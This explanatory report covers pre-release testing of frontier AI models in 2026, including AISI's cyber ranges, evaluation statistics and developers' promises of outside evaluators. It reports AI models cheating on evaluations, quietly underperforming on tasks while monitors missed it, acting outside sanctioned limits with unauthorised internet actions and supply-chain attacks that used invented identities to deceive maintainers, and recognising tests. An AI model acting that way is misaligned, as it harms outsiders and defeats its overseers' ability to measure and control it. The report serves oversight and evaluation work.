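MI5 and MI6 study the people and states that might use AI to do harm. Constantin reported that Ken McCallum, who leads MI5, opened its AI threat centre in October 2026. Metreweli told the Doha Forum that MI6 itself works with developers. Neither service needs to run its own tests before release if AISI passes on what it learns. A test can show that a model is able to help somebody attack a power station, but it is the intelligence services' job to find out whether anyone is planning to do so.

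These ties are useful to Britain, but they limit AISI's independence. It is independent of developers, but it answers to the British government and shares some of its unpublished findings with British agencies. An American developer may be comfortable with that, since American and British intelligence services have cooperated for decades, but a developer in Shanghai would have less reason to be.

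### What Metreweli's request would add

Most of the time, Anthropic and OpenAI already do what Metreweli requested. They were giving AISI early access long before her speech, and Anthropic's one clear omission came when the White House wanted American testers to go first. Metreweli addressed her request to developers, so it does little about an obstacle that a government created. Narayan's lobbying in Washington addressed that problem more directly.

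She did not name a tester, so a developer could also meet her request by letting CAISI, but not AISI, examine a model before release. Britain would then still not know what the model could do.

The request would make the most difference for developers that have no known agreement with AISI. Meta and xAI could start by acting on what they backed at Bletchley Park. xAI already shares models with CAISI, so it has less reason to call testing before release impractical. Chinese developers would have much more to do.

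If many of them agreed, AISI would have to choose what to test. The roughly one hundred people there already struggle to keep up with a few American companies that can release several frontier models in a month. Private testers such as METR could take on some of the work, and they would be a useful fallback the next time one government asks developers to withhold a model from another government.

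## What does a test before release involve, and what can it miss?

Outside testers want to know what a model is able to do and whether it will do it when asked. A model may be able to break into a company's network but refuse to. Testers have to study ability and refusal separately, and which one they are studying determines which version of the model they need.

### Agreeing terms and getting access

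The developer and the tester first agree on which model the tester will get, for how long, and what else the tester may see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats access to the model, information about it, and time as separate matters, because a developer can give a tester plenty of one and little of another.

With the shallowest access, called "black-box", testers send the model requests and read its answers, much as a customer would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes deeper levels, where testers can examine the model's internal workings, or see its training data, documentation and logs. It cites the work of AISI and CAISI as examples of deeper access. The developer decides which level to offer, and outside testers often get only black-box access.

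Both institutes often test models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal doesn't show what someone who got past the safeguards could do. For example, OpenAI let AISI test its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models with the cyber safeguards off. The drawback is that the scores apply to a version the public can't use.

### Choosing tasks and running them

A good task has a result that testers can check. In cybersecurity, they often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI has 95 cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each task covers a single skill, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an attacker must complete many steps in a row.

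Testers run each task several times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model completed a range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would see all three fail about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34), and might wrongly report that the model couldn't complete the range.

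The tester must also decide how much computing the model may use. AISI allowed 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model's results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might have got better results from it than AISI did.

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

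Testers then have to check that the model did not cheat to get its score. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the test software for the answer. Asking the models about it afterwards helped little, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the records of its published capability tests by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results, which is slow. Cheating can also ruin a test, and it seriously affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

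Running the tests can be dangerous too. In its July incident, AISI found 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, according to the AISI paper that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened its internet access controls, began monitoring tests as they ran, and redesigned some of them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume.

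### From the results to a decision

The tester reports problems to the developer, who tries to fix them, and ideally the tester then checks the fix. This check matters because the developer may block the tester's examples without solving the underlying problem.

There is little public evidence that developers usually make the fixes. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response that the company had linked to the finding.

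The 86% of findings counted as having no response may include problems that developers fixed quietly, and AISI shares many of its findings only in private. But people outside the company can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, so they have to rely on what the developer tells them.

Testers often publish their reports after the model is released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September, and AISI published its main report on the model's behaviour on 28 September. The delay gives testers time to check their work, but customers start using the model without knowing the full results. Some testing rules are also secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published its voluntary testing framework, a month after completing it.

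The developer decides whether to release the model. At Anthropic, under the policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" make the decision. Before going ahead, they must share the decision and any outside feedback with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. AISI and CAISI have no vote and can only publish their findings or try to persuade the decision-makers.

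### Attacks on computer networks

AISI's cyber tests from April are already out of date. One of them, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended network with a vulnerable path that AISI had planted for models to find. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the newest models were starting to exceed the limits of AISI's tests, so AISI built harder ones.

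The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It follows many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies, and AISI planted no way in. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported. The results were:

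| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped. AISI said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

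These results leave little doubt that both Astra models can break into a fairly well-protected network, but real attacks would be harder in some ways. Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. When the private tester Irregular measured the ability to avoid detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 52% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A company with staff who watch for intruders therefore has a better chance than Zero Energy had.

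It is unclear what OpenAI changed because of AISI's cyber tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, it rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", and AISI said its results supported that rating. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) linked those measures to the model's abilities in general and did not credit an outside test.

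### Chemistry, biology and safeguards

Because testers can't ask a volunteer to make a nerve agent with a model's help, they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and compare the model's answers with those of experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers its first two years of testing from November 2023, said that models were rapidly overtaking expert baselines in the areas it tested. But making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so it is harder to judge the danger from a biology score than from a model's success in breaking into a network.

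Testers measure safeguards by posing as malicious users and counting how often they get help that the model should refuse. Gray Swan, a private evaluator, does this with released models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

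An attacker with a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts resemble one another, which lowers the odds, but a skilled attacker learns from failures, which raises them. A developer that notices repeated attempts can also close the account. Testing only whether the model refuses would miss that protection, so testers also need to know about the developer's monitoring.

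### What a model does without being asked

AISI's early tests found no harmful spontaneous behaviour in any model, as the UK government noted when it announced the trends report. The incidents of summer 2026 made that finding out of date, and AISI designed a new test in response.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would attack outsiders to win a difficult hacking exercise. Earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder puts malicious code into software that the real target relies on. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. Other AI models simulated the computers, websites and people, so nothing could reach the real world.

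GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. Astra invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers, and sometimes sent them harmless contributions first. Nothing in its instructions encouraged this.

The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked such behaviour and added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear instructions are an easy and effective precaution, but an operator can't rely on them alone.

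In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Metreweli asked developers to keep a human at the decision point. No human answered Astra's requests in this test, and it would be useful to know how often a human refusal would have stopped the attack.

OpenAI, by contrast, said its alignment evaluations showed that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both AISI's and OpenAI's results can be right, because AISI looked at one kind of misconduct in situations chosen to provoke it, with the filters that should block such attacks turned off. A good reason to have outside testers is that someone who read only OpenAI's overall result would not have learned that Astra was worse than its predecessor in this respect.

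OpenAI included early results from AISI's test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its own alignment tests. The card now states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers run 300 trials and see no failures. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any one trial. The chance of 300 clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the 95% upper limit on *p*, set that chance to 5%:

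(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If the true failure rate were above about 1%, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A rate just under 1% is still compatible with their result, and would mean up to about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the testers can't tell from this test.

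The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Each trial is independent of the others.
- The chance of failure is the same every time.
- The trials resemble real use.
- The testers notice every failure.

Real tests often don't meet the first assumption. If the 300 trials were 60 scenarios run five times each, and all five runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the testers would have only 60 independent results. The upper limit would rise to about 5%, or 50,000 failures in a million uses. The third assumption does not hold for malicious users, because they look for requests that make a model fail.

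Testers would need about 3 million clean trials to bring the upper limit down to one in a million. That might be feasible with short questions that a computer can mark. But 3 million trials would cost about $500 million at $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

It takes far fewer trials to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't, so a short test can establish that a model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe. Under the same assumptions, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on that network.

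### Short testing windows

Testers usually get days rather than weeks, according to *Expanding External Access*, although some recent tests have lasted longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that access to unreleased models has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. AISI has even less time if American testers go first, as the White House asked in the request Kelly described.

Testers can save some time by preparing in advance. Zero Energy took five months to build, but AISI needed only four days to use it on GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers can also run many copies of a model at once. Based on the fastest and median times, AISI's 12 runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total, so they wouldn't have fit into four days (96 hours) one after another. Reading transcripts is harder to speed up this way because it takes trained people.

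Prepared tests also go out of date. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the Zero Energy test "to hold for a lot longer". Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so testers can now use it to rank stronger models only by speed and cost. Testers also can't prepare tests for dangers they haven't thought of. A few days may be enough to run existing tests for known problems, but looking for new problems takes longer.

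### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better because it predicts that someone is watching, in which case the test will understate the danger. It may also behave worse because it infers that nobody can get hurt, and the test will then overstate the danger.

Souly and colleagues encountered the second possibility. In its "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes while it works, Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real. It spotted some errors in the simulation and sometimes gave them as a reason for attacking. The researchers concluded that this may have contributed to its behaviour, but they couldn't say how much.

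They remained concerned for several reasons. Astra often attacked when it was unsure whether a target was real, and sometimes after describing the target as probably real. It also "found" errors that didn't exist, in one case deciding that a string of 64 characters had only 63 and must therefore be fake. Its talk of simulation may therefore have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause. The attacks also broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

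A low score may also mean that a model didn't try. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this.

The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic. AISI used models to run its simulation, gave them tools for producing accurate details, and let them go back and correct mistakes that Astra had noticed. This should help, but a more capable model may notice smaller mistakes. The most realistic test would use the live internet, but the July incident showed why testers are reluctant to do that.

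Testers can read a model's reasoning to help judge whether it suspects a test. This may become less reliable, since OpenAI found that Astra was better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Testers therefore also need evidence from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

### Harm before release

A test before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while it is still inside the company, and the July attack on Hugging Face wasn't the only case. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #79* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure, and had hacked into companies.

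Developers should also bring testers in earlier, during development. OpenAI said that models with Astra's cyber abilities need safeguards during development as well as before deployment. These safeguards have to guard against both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. An outside tester would need to examine the company's internal controls to know whether they work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that most outside evaluations have given testers no access to developers' live internal systems, and argued for placing evaluators inside companies.

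Earlier testing is itself risky. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and testing more capable models earlier and more often will cause more accidents unless the test environments are secure. AISI and private testers need secure environments as much as developers do.

A test before release is still useful. Release gives far more people access to a model, including some who want to do harm, and a company's own staff are a poor guide to what those people will try.

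### Changes after release

A test covers only one version of a model. After AISI first tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training. The April version had failed to complete one of AISI's two cyberattack simulations and had completed the other in only 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that the newer version completed both, which made AISI's published result out of date within weeks.

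A model can also become more dangerous after testing, even if its weights stay the same. Users may connect it to new tools or let it run for longer, and the developer may loosen a filter that annoys customers. Anyone can alter the weights of an open-weight model.

Developers could agree to have a model tested again with every substantial update. They would need to define "substantial", since they may adjust the model or its filters often and AISI couldn't test every adjustment. CAISI's agreements already allow for tests after release. *FLARE-AI* (2026) also recommends that users be able to report the problems they encounter, because they use models in ways that nobody can fully anticipate.

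User reports work well for faults that are common and not very harmful, but are much less useful for rare disasters. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the first report may come only after an attack.

### Is the science ready for audits?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argued in September 2026 that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. An auditor checks a precise claim against an agreed standard. She said that there are no agreed standards for the danger that humans lose control of AI, and that developers' claims about it are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.

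She still wants outsiders to investigate as scientists would, by forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them in many different ways and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Rival developers could then copy safety methods that work. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help decide what counts as safe enough. Readers could also judge whether the evaluators did a good job, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

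Her objection applies to some tests much more than others. Testers can report a cyber result with some confidence. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, for example, is a matter of fact, and a second tester could repeat the exercise. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a model would try to escape human control, so testers can offer only evidence that others may interpret differently.

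AISI's report on Astra's supply-chain attacks comes close to what Cotra wants. It explains how the researchers built the scenarios, prints randomly chosen examples, and gives reasons the 29% figure might be too high or too low. A reader who thinks Astra recognized the simulation can use the report to make that case.

Testers can't always be fully open about their work. METR did not publish the prompts or code behind its Hugging Face report, and a tester who finds a new way to attack power stations shouldn't publish the instructions. Developers also have to decide whether to release a model long before the science is settled. Incomplete evidence from an outsider is still better than none for that decision, as long as nobody treats a finished test as proof that the model is safe.

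## How have AI developers responded?

No developer had publicly replied to Metreweli by 7 December 2026, as far as press reports show. She spoke on a Saturday, so companies had had little more than a weekend to answer when Lin wrote about the speech on Monday morning. Some may have preferred to reply privately, since MI6 already works with developers.

The one prominent reply came from the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, who took no position on testing.

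At least one developer agrees with Metreweli about the danger. Lin reported that in October Anthropic warned investors, in documents for its planned public share sale, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of the company's views than it would be elsewhere. But Anthropic's chief executive had already written much the same in a September essay that had no such legal purpose.

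Since July, American developers had made several proposals and promises about testing, and these are the best guide to how they are likely to respond to her request.

### A standards body for the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay in July 2026 proposing a US-led standards body. He wanted testing of frontier models to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay had prompted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a body to test advanced models before deployment. This proposal is among the developers' closest to what Metreweli requested.

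Hassabis based his proposed AI standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel those who break the rules. It can do this because federal law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI standards body would depend on its members to accept its verdicts, and a developer that disliked a verdict could leave. In mid-September the three companies were still in talks and had signed nothing.

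Such a body might not be fully independent either. Its testers wouldn't answer to any single developer, but developers might jointly pay them and help write their rules. A US-led body could also be awkward for Britain, because American testers might routinely see new models before AISI does.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested in the same week that developers test each other's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", according to Rubio-Licht. Rivals have the expertise and would be keen to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them, and they might learn how a competitor's best model works. Developers guard that knowledge closely, so Musk's plan would probably give testers only limited access.

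### The September offers to admit evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on Saturday 12 September to the widespread alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation from the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should make models more capable at a slower pace, so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps, the first of which was for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

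Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his worry about the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

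Because both dangers can arise before a developer releases anything, Amodei wanted evaluators to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. They would also report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

This offer is broader than Metreweli's request, and evaluators who work inside a company can see a model early. But a commitment to give access doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to wait for the evaluators before releasing a model. Amodei wrote that companies should take enough time to make models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm this, which implies that a release might wait for them. Nobody outside the company can enforce the commitment.

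Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that evaluators would get desks and access badges, and could publish their key findings without editorial control from Anthropic, including findings about "the access they received or didn't receive". Evaluators could therefore tell the public if Anthropic kept them away from a model. This makes it harder for the company to drop its promise quietly, though it could still do so and accept the embarrassment.

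Press accounts differ on how long the arrangement is meant to last. The title of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, calls the access "permanent", but Amodei wrote only that it would be "ongoing".

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on the same day. Constantin later recounted that Altman had offered independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Musk said within hours that he supported Amodei's plan, and both Musk and Altman said they were willing to meet him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea later that week.

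Amodei thinks rivals follow Anthropic's practices because they compete for the same recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he described telling recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. He wrote that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The speed of Altman's and Musk's replies fits this theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that all three men were under pressure after Coxon's warning. Ough pointed out that the plan might keep legislators "off the labs' backs". But Amodei also asked governments to require the same of other developers, and in November he listed testing and embedded evaluators among his principles for a law, so avoiding legislation can't be his only motive.

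Ough also noted, as a reason for caution about OpenAI, that the company had announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 to work on controlling very capable AI and dissolved it within a year.

### The experts' conditions

Evaluators answered the offers with a public letter on Friday 18 September. More than 100 AI experts signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, another prominent computer scientist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organised the letter and called for evaluators inside every frontier developer, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*.

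The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) set out what the signatories wanted:

- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors.
- They should be able to speak freely to the board and other governing bodies.
- They should be free to publish their results.
- The company should not retaliate against them.
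- Each company should admit several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

METR belongs to the forum, and a month later it became the first evaluator known to have employee-like access at Anthropic. It therefore helped set the conditions for an arrangement that benefits it. For that reason the conditions should be judged on their merits, and most of them are sound. Without access to the board, for example, an evaluator has to take a complaint about management to the same managers.

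David Duvenaud, a signatory, used to lead a team at Anthropic that evaluated alignment. He told Vennavally-Rao that companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks. He also said that evaluators must not be "politically captured". AISI's independence from developers did not protect it from the White House's request that September.

No company is known to have publicly accepted the whole list by early December, but some later took steps that address parts of it. Anthropic gave METR access comparable to that of its own risk assessors and engaged more than one evaluator. Six companies agreed at the end of September that a board committee should receive reports from outside auditors. This partly meets the condition about boards, but receiving an auditor's report is less than letting the auditor raise concerns with the board directly. Press accounts of the companies'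 offers describe no comparable promise about retaliation.

Even a company that met all the conditions could read a critical report and then release the model unchanged. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted agreed ways of measuring danger, a channel for telling outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what testers find. The Belfer Center's finding that most serious results drew no specific public response supports her view. Better access gives evaluators more to report, but the only pressure it adds on companies to act is the fear of bad publicity.

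### Paying for an evaluator

Anthropic named its first partner on the day of the experts' letter. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), it said the consulting company Accenture would test its models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, would lead the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

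Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year (about £150 million), nearly twice AISI's annual budget. A single developer can therefore afford large-scale outside evaluation.

It also raises a question about independence. Constantin described the arrangement as Anthropic paying the company that will evaluate it, and noted that Accenture is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Accenture therefore has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it will evaluate. Anthropic acknowledged the funding problem in the same announcement, writing that the money should come from a shared pool or from governments, but that no such source existed yet.

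A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) said that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on what counts as dependence. Losing Anthropic's business would not ruin a company as large as Accenture, but it would surely matter to the managers in charge of the partnership. METR is better placed to report unfavorable findings because it is a nonprofit with no product to sell to Anthropic's customers.

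### OpenAI's offer of testing during training

On 22 September, ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess its models during training. The offer was for access at an earlier stage than Metreweli later requested.

Altman had promised desks and badges, but OpenAI now said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work, as it had done before. It did not name a partner, set terms or give a date. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, said the company was talking to organisations it had used before and to new ones. They included METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group. Both had investigated the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was at least considering people who had already published unwelcome findings about the company.

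OpenAI gave its priorities as independence, scientific rigour, security and clear responsibilities. These are sensible terms to cover in a contract, but on 22 September there was no contract, so it was unclear what would count as breaking the promise. The November agreements with four assessors changed that, though Mowshowitz found them weaker than Altman's pledge.

### The White House accord

The offers of mid-September had come from individual companies. On 29 September, six of them signed a joint document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

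The accord is two pages long and describes four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

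Only the third layer involves an outsider, who assesses the company's controls rather than testing its models. Suppose a developer has a rule that it will question every new model about nerve agents and hold back any that scores above some limit. An auditor can confirm that the developer asked the questions and obeyed the rule, but someone would have to test the model independently to find out whether the questions were good. A company could therefore follow the accord, as Mascellino described it, without letting any outsider test a particular model before release.

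The accord still has value. It committed Meta and xAI, which had made no detailed offers of their own, to accepting an outside auditor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which would make it easier to see if one of them was falling behind. The accord also addresses models that hack into systems without permission, which suggests that the signatories had learned something from the summer, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

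The accord places no legal requirements on its signatories, though its text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The King's principles

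King Charles III and technology executives unveiled ten principles on the existential risks of AI in the week of the Doha speech. Metreweli evidently saw them as a voluntary commitment, since she cited the King when she argued against waiting for compulsion.

Gulf News did not name the executives in its report of her speech, or connect the principles with testing before release. The King cannot penalise a company that ignores the principles, but he can draw attention to them, which works best when a promise is specific enough for outsiders to check. A journalist can find out whether a company had a model tested before launch, but would struggle to establish whether the company had developed it "responsibly".

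### METR inside Anthropic

Of the companies that made promises in September, Anthropic has the best-documented record of keeping them. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR had started work there. It was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic gave the six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (in Ukrainian). It encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. The company said it can make METR withhold only narrow categories of information, which it defined in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a deletion was justified, without revealing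 what was deleted.

METR published two results on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had written in August about the danger of AI systems doing AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

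This is a real disagreement about the risk that Metreweli called imminent, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish it, which is good evidence that the right to publish is meaningful. But the review came out 113 days after 15 July. A developer may release several models in a season, so a delay that long leaves less time to act on a warning.

The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

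That explanation is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help competitors do the same, which might accelerate the race that worries Metreweli and Amodei. But the deletions are hard to reconcile with the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR wrote that, for this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. The work may have begun under older terms, or Anthropic may apply broader terms to its most sensitive research. The published categories may therefore not be the limit of what Anthropic can remove.

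METR reported that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even the researchers who saw it, on both sides, were very uncertain what it meant. That makes the omission matter more, because other scientists can't examine and debate the evidence, which Cotra would like them to do. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This at least shows readers what is missing, which is more than most company safety reports do.

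None of this work tested a new model before its release, which is what Metreweli wants. A developer can be very open with one evaluator and still not allow such testing. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access in October, a few weeks after it had released Mythos 5.1 without AISI seeing the model.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

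The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are compatible on some points. Someone who works with an outside evaluator has to pass on information, and may do that job well while breaking a rule about what to share. Without knowing what the researchers told METR, outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable, or whether OpenAI would have enforced it as strictly against someone who had leaked to a friendlier audience. OpenAI may be unable to publish what they said without revealing the information it wanted to protect.

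Only 17 days earlier, OpenAI had said it was negotiating with groups including METR. Whoever is right, the effect on other employees is the same. Evaluators rely on staff to tell them which experiments went badly and which records are worth reading, and staff who are afraid for their jobs will say less. The experts had asked for protection for evaluators, and the episode suggests that employees who talk to evaluators need it too, along with clear written rules about what they may say. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's researchers like colleagues is a step in that direction, but nobody yet knows how Anthropic would react if an employee told them something that badly embarrassed the company.

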